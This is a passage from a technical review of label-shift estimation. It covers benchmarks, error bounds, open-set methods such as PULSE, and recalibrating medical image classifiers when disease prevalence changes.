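True labels from the target can settle questions that unlabelled data cannot, but how many the team needs depends on which cases it labels. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting that the 15.3% estimate is wrong, at the 5% significance level. If it treats the estimate as exact, it needs to label about 330 patients chosen at random. If it labels only patients who tested positive, about 25 are enough, because half of them are ill, whereas the estimate implies that 76% are.

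That shortcut fails when the problem is lost sensitivity. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, then 61% of the people who test positive are ill, which is close to the 60% implied by the mistaken estimate. The discrepancy is larger among people who test negative, 3.4% of whom are ill, compared with the implied 0.9%. Detecting it takes about 200 labels. A team that does not know what has gone wrong should therefore label random samples of both groups rather than rely on patients who received a definitive diagnosis, since doctors don't choose those patients at random.

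It is safer to check whether the labelled and unlabelled estimates agree before averaging them, because the combined estimator of Vaz and colleagues calculates its weights on the assumption that weak prior shift holds. In the example with 1,000 unlabelled cases and 50 labelled ones, it would give the ratio estimate about 90% of the weight, so the combined estimate would be nearly 15% even if exactly 10% of the labelled patients were ill.

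### Experiments in which the inputs also change

*RLSbench* tests what happens when the class frequencies change freely and the inputs within each class change by a limited amount, which Garg and colleagues call *relaxed label shift*. In symbols, some measure of distance D satisfies

D(p(x | y), q(x | y)) ≤ ε for every class y

The researchers did not measure ε, because it is hard to verify from finite samples. They used 14 datasets of images, text and tables that exist in several versions, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, or tissue images from different hospitals. These gave 56 pairs of source and target. For each pair, they used five settings, the original target class frequencies and four strengths of Dirichlet shift, and made two random draws of each, for a total of 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models.

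Most of the models used *domain adaptation*, in which a network learns from both labelled source data and unlabelled target data. One common approach trains the network so that its internal features have the same distribution in both datasets. This can make the classifier worse when the class frequencies differ. Suppose every image shows a cat or a dog, and dogs make up half of the source images but 90% of the target images. The feature distributions can match only if the network gives many of the dogs the features of cats. Under severe label shift, all but one of the popular methods tended to do worse than a model trained on the source data alone.

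The researchers then added two corrections. During training, they resampled both datasets to balance the classes, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target data. After training, they estimated the target class frequencies with RLLS, MLLS or plain averaging and reweighted the model's scores. Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the class frequencies changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the frequencies stayed the same.

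Reweighting alone significantly improved accuracy under the three strongest levels of label shift. When the class frequencies changed little or not at all, it usually made no significant difference, but it slightly reduced accuracy for three of the adaptation methods. This is what one would expect if violations of the label-shift assumption add an error to the estimated frequencies, because such an error matters less when the real shift is large.

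The quality of the estimates depended on how well the classifier performed on the new inputs. On images, and on tabular data under severe shift, RLLS estimated the class frequencies more accurately with an adapted classifier than with one trained only on the source data. On text, adaptation did not improve the estimates, and the source-only model with reweighted scores had the best overall accuracy. More accurate estimates led to larger gains from reweighting.

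Garg and colleagues conclude that how well the estimators work depends on how the inputs within each class change, and that no one had yet explained this mathematically.

*Generalised label shift*, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced in 2020, requires only that some learned representation of the input keeps the same distribution within each class, much as weak prior shift requires this of a score. Their methods weight the source classes while training the network to make source and target features match. In *RLSbench*, the weighted methods did better than their unweighted versions, but they still often did worse than the source-only model under severe shift, and older methods with the two corrections beat them. Without target labels, training can only match the overall mixture of features, so, as with the mixture test, the mixture can fit even when the classes do not.

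### Later theory on the size of the error

Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, supplies part of the missing theory for maximum likelihood. Suppose a share λ of the target cases comes from some other distribution, and the classifier's probabilities are otherwise exactly right. With m target cases and k classes, the estimated frequencies satisfy

C × (total error)² ≤ λ + [k log(m/k) + ξ]/m

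with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ). The total error is the sum of the absolute errors over the classes, measured against the frequencies among the uncontaminated cases. The constant C depends on how well separated the classes are. An earlier guarantee by Dussap and colleagues covered only a specific kind of contamination, but here the extra cases can have any distribution at all.

The bound implies that a little contamination can do only limited harm, but that more data will not remove that harm. With two classes and 1,000 target cases, the sampling term is about 0.012 (leaving out ξ), so a contamination rate well below 1.2% makes little difference. With a million cases, the term is about 0.00003, and even a contamination rate of 0.1% would dominate the bound.

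In the example of the false rise, the healthy people who look ill make up 5.3% of the population. The square root of 0.053 is 0.23, so the bound allows a total error of at least 23 points divided by the square root of C. The actual total error is about 10 points, split evenly between the two classes.

When every input changes a little, the bound replaces λ with the squared Hellinger distance between the distribution of target inputs and the mixture that label shift would have produced. Another version adds a term for errors in the classifier's probabilities. Lecestre shows how the error depends on the violation, but a team cannot use these bounds to calculate its own error without knowing the size of the violation, which generally requires labels.

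### Letting a few features change with the labels

Sparse joint shift, which the first section introduced, lets a few features change along with the class. If s stands for those features and r for the remaining ones, it requires that

q(r | s, y) = p(r | s, y)

If s is the patient's age group, this amounts to label shift within each age group. An analyst who knew that age was the only such feature could run BBSE separately for older and younger patients.

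*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* simulates this with COVID-19 test records. The source and target each contain equal numbers of older and younger people. In the source, 40% of each group test positive. In the target, 80% of the older group and 50% of the younger group do, as if a new variant were more dangerous to older people. The last column of the table gives the weights calculated from the correct overall prevalence of 65%, assuming label shift.

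| Group | Share of source | Share of target | True weight | Weight under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, positive | 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| Older, negative | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Younger, positive | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| Younger, negative | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The paper's method, SEES, does not require the user to specify which feature has changed. The version for discrete data tries each feature in turn, fitting weights to make the source match the target's joint distribution of that feature, one other feature and the model's prediction. It then selects the feature that fits best, and here it correctly selected age. The model's accuracy had fallen by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a fall of 16.7 points, BBSE 26.3, and KLIEP, a method for covariate shift, 1.6.

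The simulated shift satisfied the label-shift assumption by construction. A harder test used real datasets on employment, income and insurance, divided by state or year. The table shows the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, of the estimated change in accuracy.

| Method | Employment | Income | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES for continuous features | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| SEES for discrete features | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
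| BBSE | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| KLIEP | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The paper's headline error reduction of up to 66% is for SEES relative to KLIEP on the insurance data. Compared with BBSE, the better version of SEES reduced the error by 19% to 44%, and the discrete version did slightly worse than BBSE on insurance. These results measure the model's accuracy, so they do not show how well SEES estimates prevalence under real shifts.

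SEES's extra flexibility made it slightly less accurate than BBSE when only the class frequencies changed. Its error often grew as more features changed along with the labels. If more than half of the features may change, the data no longer determine a single answer.

Tasche considers sparse joint shift a suitable basis for estimating class frequencies. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) focuses on the special case it describes as most important, in which the probability of the label given certain features changes. In the COVID-19 simulation, for example, the age groups stay the same size while their infection rates change.

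### Estimating class frequencies under covariate shift

Damke and Hüllermeier study social networks, where the task might be to estimate how many users hold an opinion. Label shift is a poor assumption if the labelled users and the target users come from different parts of the network. The target users may, for example, include more people who disagree with their neighbours, and these people are harder to classify.

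For example, suppose a proposal is supported by 80% of users in one community and 20% in another. The source data has equal numbers of users from each, and the classifier predicts support for everyone in the first community and opposition for everyone in the second. Its sensitivity is then 80% and its false-positive rate 20%. If 90% of the target users belong to the first community, true support is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, but the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.90 − 0.20)/0.60, or 117%.

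The remedy is to measure the error rates again after weighting each source case by ρ(x) = q(x)/p(x), which says how much more common its kind of input is in the target:

q(ŷ | y) = (sum of ρ(x) over source cases of class y with prediction ŷ) / (sum of ρ(x) over all source cases of class y)

The unknown class frequencies cancel in the division, so the method does not need them. In the example, ρ is 1.8 for the first community and 0.2 for the second. The sensitivity becomes 97.3% and the false-positive rate becomes 69.2%, so the formula gives 74%.

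Damke and Hüllermeier estimate ρ from how close users are to one another in the network. They had already applied this estimate to the confusion-matrix correction. In the 2026 paper, they extend it to KDEy, where it outperformed the standard methods under shifts between parts of a network.

Averaging the classifier's scores would also give 74% here if the scores were 0.8 and 0.2, because that average is valid under covariate shift. The reweighted confusion matrix works without calibrated scores but needs a good estimate of ρ, which is hard to obtain for complex inputs.

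The result of 117% is at least a clear sign that the label-shift assumption has failed. If 70% of the target users belonged to the first community, the usual formula would give 83% and the reweighted one 62%, and the predictions would be consistent with both. The right estimate would depend on how the sample arose. It would be 62% if the platform had sampled more heavily from the first community, but it could be 83% if opinion had shifted across the whole network and supporters had moved to the community where most people agreed with them.

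## What happens when a class absent from training appears?

BBSE and MLLS divide the whole target population among the classes in the source data, including any cases that belong to none of them. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a monkey, which a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and cats has to label as one or the other. In medicine, the new class could be a new disease, such as COVID-19 when it first appeared.

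### How the new class distorts the estimate

The classifier from the section on BBSE recognises each of its three classes 80% of the time and makes each possible error 10% of the time. Suppose the target is 60% class A, 30% B and 10% a new class D, with no C, and the classifier labels 80% of D's members as C, 10% as A and 10% as B. Its predictions are then 52% A, 31% B and 17% C, the same as for a target of 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. BBSE therefore estimates that C makes up 10% of the target when it is absent, and no test on the hard predictions can detect the mistake.

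The size of the error depends on how the classifier labels examples of the new class. If it labelled all of them C, the estimate for C would be 12.9%, and those for A and B would each be 1.4 points too low. If it divided them equally among the known classes, each estimate would be 3.3 points too high. The estimates add up to 100% in both cases, so checking their total would not reveal the error.

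Soft predictions also sum to one over the known classes, so MLLS has the same problem. The mixture test from the previous section may detect examples of the new class if their scores are unusual, but a network trained on dogs and not monkeys can classify both with equal confidence.

### When the data determine the new class's share

*Open-set label shift* allows for one extra class. The known classes keep their input distributions, their shares may change, and the target may contain a class that the source lacks. With k known classes, the target inputs have the distribution

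q(x) = Σᵧ q(y) p(x | y) + α g(x)

where α is the share of the new class and g(x) is the distribution of its inputs. Both are unknown, which is too much freedom. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, show why in one step. Take any solution, move half of every known class into the new class, and adjust g(x) to match. The target inputs are the same as before, but the new class is now larger.

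With a single known class, this is the problem of *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which the labelled cases are all positive and the unlabelled ones are a mixture of positives and negatives. Estimating the share of positives in that mixture is called *mixture proportion estimation*. Suppose there are three kinds of input:

| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, from the source | 60% | 30% | 10% |
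| Target | 48% | 27% | 25% |

If the whole target belonged to the known class, 60% of it would be of kind 1. Only 48% is, so the known class makes up at most 48/60 = 80% of the target, and the new class at least 20%. If the new class never produces inputs of kind 1, its share is exactly 20%. Without that assumption, its share could be anything from 20% to 100%. For example, it would be 50% if 36% of the new class's inputs were of kind 1, 24% of kind 2 and 40% of kind 3.

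*DEDPUL* (2019), a method for positive-unlabelled learning, estimates the upper limit on the known class's share and acknowledges that the true share may be lower. The usual justification for reporting this limit as the answer is *irreducibility*, which *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines as the assumption that the new class is not a mixture containing the known one. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes the same choice as a convention that makes the two components as different as possible.

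*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly even under irreducibility. Inputs that only the known class produces may be very rare. If they make up 0.1% of that class, a sample of 1,000 known cases will contain about one.

With several known classes, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, prove that there must be a region of inputs where the new class never occurs and where the known classes have distinguishable patterns. (As with the confusion matrix, no class's pattern may be a weighted combination of the others.) They call this *weak positivity*, and also show that it is not enough. Here is a small example:

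| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Class B | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Target | 38% | 24% | 38% |

The target could be 60% A, 20% B and 20% a new class that produces only inputs of kind 3. It could equally be 20% A, 60% B and 20% a new class that produces only inputs of kind 1. Both mixtures satisfy weak positivity, so to tell them apart an analyst would have to know which kinds of input the new class never produces.

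Either of two stronger conditions is enough to determine the class proportions in the target data, including the new class's share. *Strong positivity* requires each known class to have some inputs that no other class, known or new, produces. *Separability* requires that the new class share no inputs with any known class and that the known classes have distinguishable patterns of inputs. Unlabelled target data alone cannot confirm either condition, because it mixes the new class's inputs with the rest.

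### PULSE

Under strong positivity, a simple method is to treat each known class in turn as the positive class, estimate its share of the target, and subtract the total from 100% to get the share of the new class. But mixture proportion estimates tend to be too high, and the errors add up. If the estimates for A and B in the opening example were 63% and 31.5% instead of 60% and 30%, the estimated share of the new class would be 5.5% instead of 10%.

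Garg and colleagues avoid the subtraction with a method called PULSE (positive and unlabelled learning post label shift estimation):

1. Train an ordinary classifier on part of the source data.
2. For each known class, find a threshold above which nearly all cases belong to that class. Divide the share of target cases above it by the share of the class's held-out source cases above it. If 12% of the target and 40% of class A score above the threshold, A's estimated share is 12/40 = 30%.
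3. Rescale these estimates to add up to one. They now describe only the mix of known classes.
4. Resample the source data to match that mix. The target is then a mixture of the resampled source and the new class, which is a single positive-unlabelled problem.
5. Train a second network to distinguish the resampled source from the target, and use its scores to estimate the share of the new class. Alternate between the two tasks.
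6. Combine the networks. The second gives the probability that a case is new, and the first, adjusted for the new mix, divides the remaining probability among the known classes.

Rescaling in step 3 removes any error that multiplies all the estimates by the same factor. In the example, it changes 63% and 31.5% to 66.7% and 33.3%, the correct mix of A and B.

Many of the target cases used in step 5 belong to known classes, and a flexible network could memorise them as "target" and then treat similar cases as new. To prevent this, each training round discards the target cases that look most like source cases. The number discarded is proportional to the current estimate of the known classes' share of the target data.

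The researchers tested PULSE on seven datasets of images, texts and biological measurements. They selected some classes at random, removed them from the source and merged them into one new class, which made up between 22% and 64% of the target. The table gives the error in the new class's estimated share, in percentage points, and the percentage of target cases classified correctly. The "discriminator" learns to distinguish source from target without correcting for label shift.

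| Dataset | Share error: discriminator | Share error: one class at a time | Share error: PULSE | Accuracy: source classifier | Accuracy: PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 67.1 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6 | 29.8 | 7.8 | 46.6 | 63.4 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 13.5 | 39.4 | 5.4 | 32.0 | 58.0 |
| Newsgroups (texts) | 17.6 | 37.3 | 6.1 | 39.3 | 62.2 |
| Tabula Muris (biology) | 7.1 | 30.7 | 5.8 | 33.8 | 87.8 |
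| BreakHis (tumour cells) | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| DermNet (skin disease) | 8.3 | 31.3 | 4.3 | 41.4 | 48.9 |

PULSE had the smallest error in estimating the new class's share in six of the seven rows. The discriminator did better on CIFAR-100, although the paper describes PULSE as the best method on every dataset. An error of five or six points is tolerable when the new class makes up half of the target, but it would be more than twice the true share of a disease that affects 2% of patients.

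The one-class-at-a-time method recognised 99% of the new cases on CIFAR-100, but only because it rejected most cases as new. Its accuracy on the known classes was 23%.

The experiments used data constructed to satisfy the label-shift assumption. PULSE also needs, for every known class, a group of high-scoring cases that nearly all belong to that class, and Garg and colleagues warn that it can fail without such a group.

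### Allowing the new class to overlap

If a new disease resembles the known ones, no region may be free of it. Liu and colleagues replace the region with an assumption about the shape of the distributions. They assume that each class's distribution, including the new one's, is a reference distribution f₀ multiplied by a simple exponential factor:

f_y(x) = f₀(x) exp(a_y + b_y · φ(x))

The analyst chooses the features φ(x), and an EM algorithm estimates everything else, including f₀. Normal distributions with different means and the same variance fit this model, even though they overlap everywhere. The method also gives confidence intervals, which PULSE does not.

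In simulations with four such bell curves and a new class making up 40% of the target, the typical error in its estimated share was 4 points, compared with 10 for PULSE. The 95% intervals contained the true shares 93% to 95% of the time. These simulations were favourable because the data fit the model exactly.

Results on a dataset of mobile phones were more mixed. The researchers removed the most expensive of four price classes from the training data and tried to estimate the class shares in the target data.

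| Price class | True share | Liu and colleagues | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20.7% | 11.2% |
| Medium | 20% | 18.8% | 13.3% |
| High | 20% | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Very high (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.8% |

PULSE's estimates were far off for the known classes but slightly closer than the more elaborate model's for the new class. This example therefore does not favour the more elaborate model for a team that only needs to know how many cases belong to the new class.

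### Using an out-of-distribution detector

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how likely an input is to belong to any of the known classes. In *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) combine such a detector with an ordinary classifier, without retraining either. They also need reference examples of unfamiliar inputs, which they make by adding random noise to source images.

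The method has three stages. Suppose the detector's scores average 0.9 on known cases and 0.2 on the reference examples.

1. *Find the source share that the detector implies.* If the scores are correct probabilities for some population, their average there must equal its share ρ of known cases. Solving 0.9ρ + 0.2(1 − ρ) = ρ gives ρ = 2/3.
2. *Run EM with one extra class.* Multiply the classifier's scores by the detector's score h(x), and give the new class the remaining 1 − h(x). The algorithm is then the same as for MLLS.
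3. *Correct the share of newcomers.* If the detector's scores average 0.83 in the target, the known share is (0.83 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 90%, which leaves 10% for the new class.

The third stage is the ratio estimator from the section on BBSE. It no longer requires a calibrated detector, but the detector must give every known class the same average score unless the mix of known classes has stayed the same. Actual examples of the new class must also score like the reference examples. If they averaged 0.5 instead of 0.2, a true share of 10% would raise the target average to 0.86, and the estimate would be only 5.7%.

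Ye and colleagues tested five detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, using images from other datasets as the new class. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated weights on CIFAR-10 when the known classes shifted randomly (α = 1) and the new-class images resembled the known ones. OpenMax models the features of each class, KNN measures an image's distance to the nearest training images, and ASH removes some of the network's activations before scoring.

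| New images per known image | BBSE | MLLS | With OpenMax | With KNN | With ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.280 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.284 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.103 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.619 |

When half of the target data belonged to the new class, a good detector cut the error by a factor of 4 to 10. When only 1% did, ignoring the new class worked better. The version that used ASH as its detector performed poorly in all cases. The choice of detector therefore matters as much as the decision to allow for a new class.

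On CIFAR-100, the OpenMax version did better than MLLS even when only 1% of the images came from outside the training classes (0.062 against 0.162). Such a small share can hardly explain so large a gap, so OpenMax may also have improved the scores for the known classes.

Correcting the predictions with better weights raised accuracy only slightly, by at most 0.2 points over the baseline on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on CIFAR-100.

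### When the known classes change too

A new class may emerge while the known classes are also changing in appearance. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that strong positivity is then no longer enough, because in the worst case no algorithm can recognise the new class better than chance. They assume instead that a model can separate the new class perfectly from the known ones, and that every kind of known case in the target also occurs in the source.

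The CoLOR method looks for a rule that flags as many target cases as possible while flagging less than 1% of source cases. Suppose one subtype of a known disease grows from 5% of the source to 30% of the target. A network that learns to distinguish source from target may flag the subtype because it has become more common. CoLOR cannot flag it, because doing so would flag 5% of the source. CoLOR could still mistake a subtype for a new class if it made up only 0.5% of the source and grew in the target.

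In a simplified mathematical setting, Chaudhari and colleagues show that this advantage can be large when the new class is rare and the known class has shifted. The discriminator can then rank new cases worse than chance, while their rule ranks them almost perfectly. CoLOR also outperformed existing methods on photographs and product reviews, where the new class made up 7% to 16% of the target data on average.

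### What a monitoring team can do

Labelling a few cases is the most direct check, as long as the labellers can answer "none of these". In the opening example, 47% of the cases with prediction C belong to the new class. Five random cases with that prediction would include at least one from the new class 96% of the time, whereas a random sample of the whole target would need 29 cases for a 95% chance. A team that doesn't know which predicted class contains the new cases can label five from each.

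A detector is needed when the new class is rarer, because random labeling takes many more cases to find it. Suppose the new class makes up 1% of the target data, and a detector flags 80% of its cases and 5% of cases from known classes. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case of the new class, the team would need to label about 300 random cases, but only 20 flagged ones.

Labelling only the flagged cases undercounts the new class, because the detector misses some of its members. Its share can be estimated by also labelling a random sample of unflagged cases and weighting each group by its size. If 10% of the target is new, the same detector flags 12.5% of all cases. Labelling 50 cases from each group then gives a standard error of 2.0 points, about the same as labelling 215 cases drawn at random from the whole target. This estimate requires no assumption about label shift or about what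 the new class looks like.

The unfamiliar cases may belong to more than one new class. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026), which studies how to choose cases for labelling when unknown classes are present, also estimates the total number of classes. On CIFAR-100, with 20 to 40 classes known, its estimates had the right order of magnitude. The paper notes that the number depends partly on how classes are defined, since the same images can be grouped into 20 broad classes or 100 narrow ones.

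Until the team has enough labelled examples of the new class, it can send flagged cases to a person. Once it has enough, it can add the new class to the confusion matrix as a fourth class. The original classifier still makes only three kinds of prediction, too few to determine four shares, so the detector's flag has to serve as the fourth. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) extends prediction sets to cases that may belong to a previously unseen class.

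## What do prevalence changes do to medical image classifiers?

Suppose a hospital develops a classifier for a disease that affects 10% of its patients, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 patients, it produces 900 true positives and 450 false positives, so 67% of its positive results are correct. A screening programme then adopts it for a population in which 1% have the disease. Even if the sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the classifier now produces 90 true positives and 495 false positives per 10,000 people, so 15% of its positive results are correct.

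### Which measures depend on prevalence

The table shows the same classifier at three levels of prevalence. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The *F1 score* combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the predicted and true classes.

| Measure | 50% prevalence | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
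| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 67% | 15% |
| Negative predictive value | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| F1 score | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The area under the ROC curve does not depend on prevalence either, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, however many there are of each.

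Accuracy rises slightly as the disease becomes rarer, because the classifier is a little more accurate on healthy people than on sick people, and there are now more healthy people. This happens even though most positive results are now wrong. At 1% prevalence, a classifier that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

If a study reports sensitivity and specificity, readers can calculate the other measures for their own population as long as label shift holds, which they can't do if it reports only an F1 score from a balanced test set. However, error rates often change along with prevalence, as discussed in the section on when label shift holds.

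### Thirty tasks with simulated shifts

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 public datasets. The images included X-rays, MRI scans, retinal photographs, microscope images and several kinds of endoscopy. Each dataset had 1,200 to 121,583 images and two to eight classes.

For each task, the researchers trained a network and set aside 30% of the images to represent the population a clinic would use it on. They drew samples from those images with *imbalance ratios* (the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest) from 1 to 10. With two classes, a ratio of 10 means the rarer class makes up 9.1% of the sample.

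The scores became less calibrated as the shift grew, and temperature scaling did not solve the problem. The only method that kept calibration error close to zero throughout was BCTS (which the paper calls affine scaling) with each calibration image weighted by q(y)/p(y). The weights make the calibration set resemble the new population, so the bias terms fit the new class frequencies.

In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 73.9% of the development patients had benign nodules, compared with 52.2% of the test patients. Under label shift, that change multiplies every patient's odds of cancer by 2.6, so a risk of 30% becomes 53%. Temperature scaling cannot produce this change. Correcting for the new class frequencies reduced the calibration error, both overall and for the malignant class.

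On the 24 two-class tasks, recalibration reduced the error rate by an average of 25% in relative terms. After recalibration, choosing the more probable class was close to optimal for accuracy at every imbalance ratio, but it was not optimal for the F1 score or MCC. The threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 achievable with the classifier's scores, so it changes with prevalence. Thresholds tuned on development data also stopped being optimal when prevalence changed.

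Without recalibration, accuracy on the balanced development test set differed from accuracy in the new population by up to 18 percentage points. The F1 score differed by up to 0.46 and MCC by up to 0.32.

With recalibration, the largest gap in accuracy grew to 41 points, but this probably does not mean that recalibration failed. A recalibrated model favours the common class, so it does well in the new population and badly on the balanced test set. A two-class model that always chose the common class would be right 50% of the time on balanced data and 90.9% of the time at a ratio of 10, a gap of 41 points. A balanced test set is therefore unsuitable for measuring the accuracy of a model adjusted for a different population.

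Few researchers seem to take these precautions. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers from January 2020 to March 2023 that used the same datasets. Only one explicitly mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

### A workflow for a new hospital

Godau and colleagues propose five steps for moving a trained classifier to a new population:

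1. Estimate the new class frequencies from medical records, epidemiological studies or the model's outputs, and check that the disease causes the appearance of the image and not the reverse.
2. Recalibrate the scores with the class weights.
3. Measure performance by expected cost, using the new class frequencies.
4. For each patient, choose the class with the lowest expected cost.
5. Validate the result on real data from the new hospital.

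The first four steps need no labels from the new hospital, but the researchers call the fifth indispensable.

The expected cost is

Σₖ q(k) Σⱼ c(k, j) R(k, j)

where c(k, j) is the cost of classifying a member of class k as j, and R(k, j) is how often that happens, measured on labelled development data. If every error costs 1, the expected cost is the error rate.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad in the screening programme with 1% prevalence, the classifier's expected loss per person is 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.051, compared with 0.01 for never flagging anyone. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 0.070 with the classifier and 0.20 for never flagging anyone. The programme can make this comparison before it screens anyone, provided that the error rates carry over.

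### How accurate the assumed prevalence must be

To test the effect of an inaccurate prevalence estimate, Godau and colleagues added random errors to the class frequencies and repeated their experiments. Calibration, decisions and estimates of expected cost all remained good. They describe the errors as slight, though, and do not derive a limit beyond which the workflow fails.

The experiments also leave out rare diseases, because prevalence in the two-class tasks never fell below 9.1%. The error in a patient's score depends on the ratio of the assumed to the true odds of disease, so misjudging prevalence by two percentage points distorts the score more when the disease is rare. If the true prevalence is 9.1% and the assumed prevalence is 11.1%, every patient's odds are 25% too high, and a true risk of 20% is reported as 24%. If the true prevalence is 1% and the assumed prevalence is 3%,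 the odds are about three times their true value, and the same risk is reported as 43%.

Some summary measures depend much less than others on the assumed prevalence. Assuming a prevalence of 3% instead of 1% raises the classifier's expected error rate only from 5.05% to 5.15%, but it raises the expected positive predictive value from 15% to 36%. A stable expected error rate is therefore weak evidence that the programme has the prevalence right.

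### Telling a prevalence change from a new scanner

*Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* notes that correcting predictions without labels requires an assumption about what has changed. BBSE and MLLS assume that prevalence has changed. The method in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), UPA, instead assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly the same, and recalibrates a model after a change of scanner. That assumption may be reasonable for screening programmes in similar populations, but the paper advises against using UPA automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown.

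Roschewitz and colleagues, whose combined test of outputs and image features appeared in the section on detection, extend it to identify which kind of change has taken place. After the combined test raises an alarm, the procedure continues as follows:

1. Estimate the new class frequencies from the model's outputs, assuming label shift.
2. Resample the reference images to match those frequencies.
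3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ significantly, attribute the change to prevalence.
4. If they still differ, compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that both prevalence and the images have changed. Otherwise, conclude that only the images have.

The estimator in the first step looks for weights w that satisfy, for every class i,

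p(i) = (1/m) Σₓ p(i | x) / Σⱼ w(j) p(j | x)

where the outer sum covers the m new images. MLLS meets the same condition at its maximum if it gives every class a share above zero, so this estimator also needs calibrated scores. (The paper defines label shift as leaving p(y | x) unchanged, but its resampling step relies on the usual definition, in which p(x | y) stays the same.)

The image features come from a second network. The researchers got the best results from *self-supervised* networks, which learn from images without labels. With 250 chest X-rays, these networks detected 85% of changes in the proportion of men and women on average, and with 1,000 they detected all of them. The diagnostic model's own features did worse, and in one dataset they failed to reveal a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even with large samples. Training a network to find pneumonia does little to make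 it retain details that don't help with that task. A self-supervised network trained on ordinary photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, so a hospital may not have to train its own.

The experiments used two collections of chest X-rays (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), mammograms from six scanners, and retinal images from India, France and the United States. The researchers resampled the images to create each shift and repeated every test 200 times. The table shows how often the procedure correctly identified the type of shift, averaged over shift sizes.

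| Change | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and sex, RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
| Prevalence and sex, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Prevalence and scanner, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Prevalence and scanner, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Prevalence and site, retinal images | 1,000 | 100% |

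Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that 500 images are enough for more than 80% accuracy on all the shifts and datasets, but for combined changes, three of their five averages are below 80% even with 1,000 images. When nothing had changed, the combined test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended, except on the mammograms, where it did so slightly more often.

Small samples can also bias the result. The procedure attributes the shift to prevalence alone when the features no longer differ *significantly*, which may only mean that there are too few images to detect a difference.

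The procedure has another weakness that more data would not remove. In the pneumonia clinic from the first section, a new scanner put the telltale shadow on 4.9% of healthy patients' X-rays, while the prevalence of pneumonia did not change. From yes-or-no outputs, the first step would estimate a prevalence of 6.2%. After resampling the reference images to 6.2% pneumonia, the outputs would match again, but the features would still differ because of the scanner. The result would be a false finding that both prevalence and image appearance had changed. Continuous scores would make the mistake detectable unless the scanner also made healthy patients score like ill ones. A clinic that gets the answer "both" should therefore check some labels before using the estimated prevalence to correct its classifier.

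The procedure also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records such as patients' age and sex. These would help explain a change in the images, but they would not reveal a change in prevalence.

### A check against real diagnoses

Godau, Roschewitz and their colleagues simulated prevalence shifts by resampling labelled images, so label shift was guaranteed. A harder test is to apply a model at a different hospital, estimate the class frequencies from its outputs and compare them with the frequencies among confirmed diagnoses.

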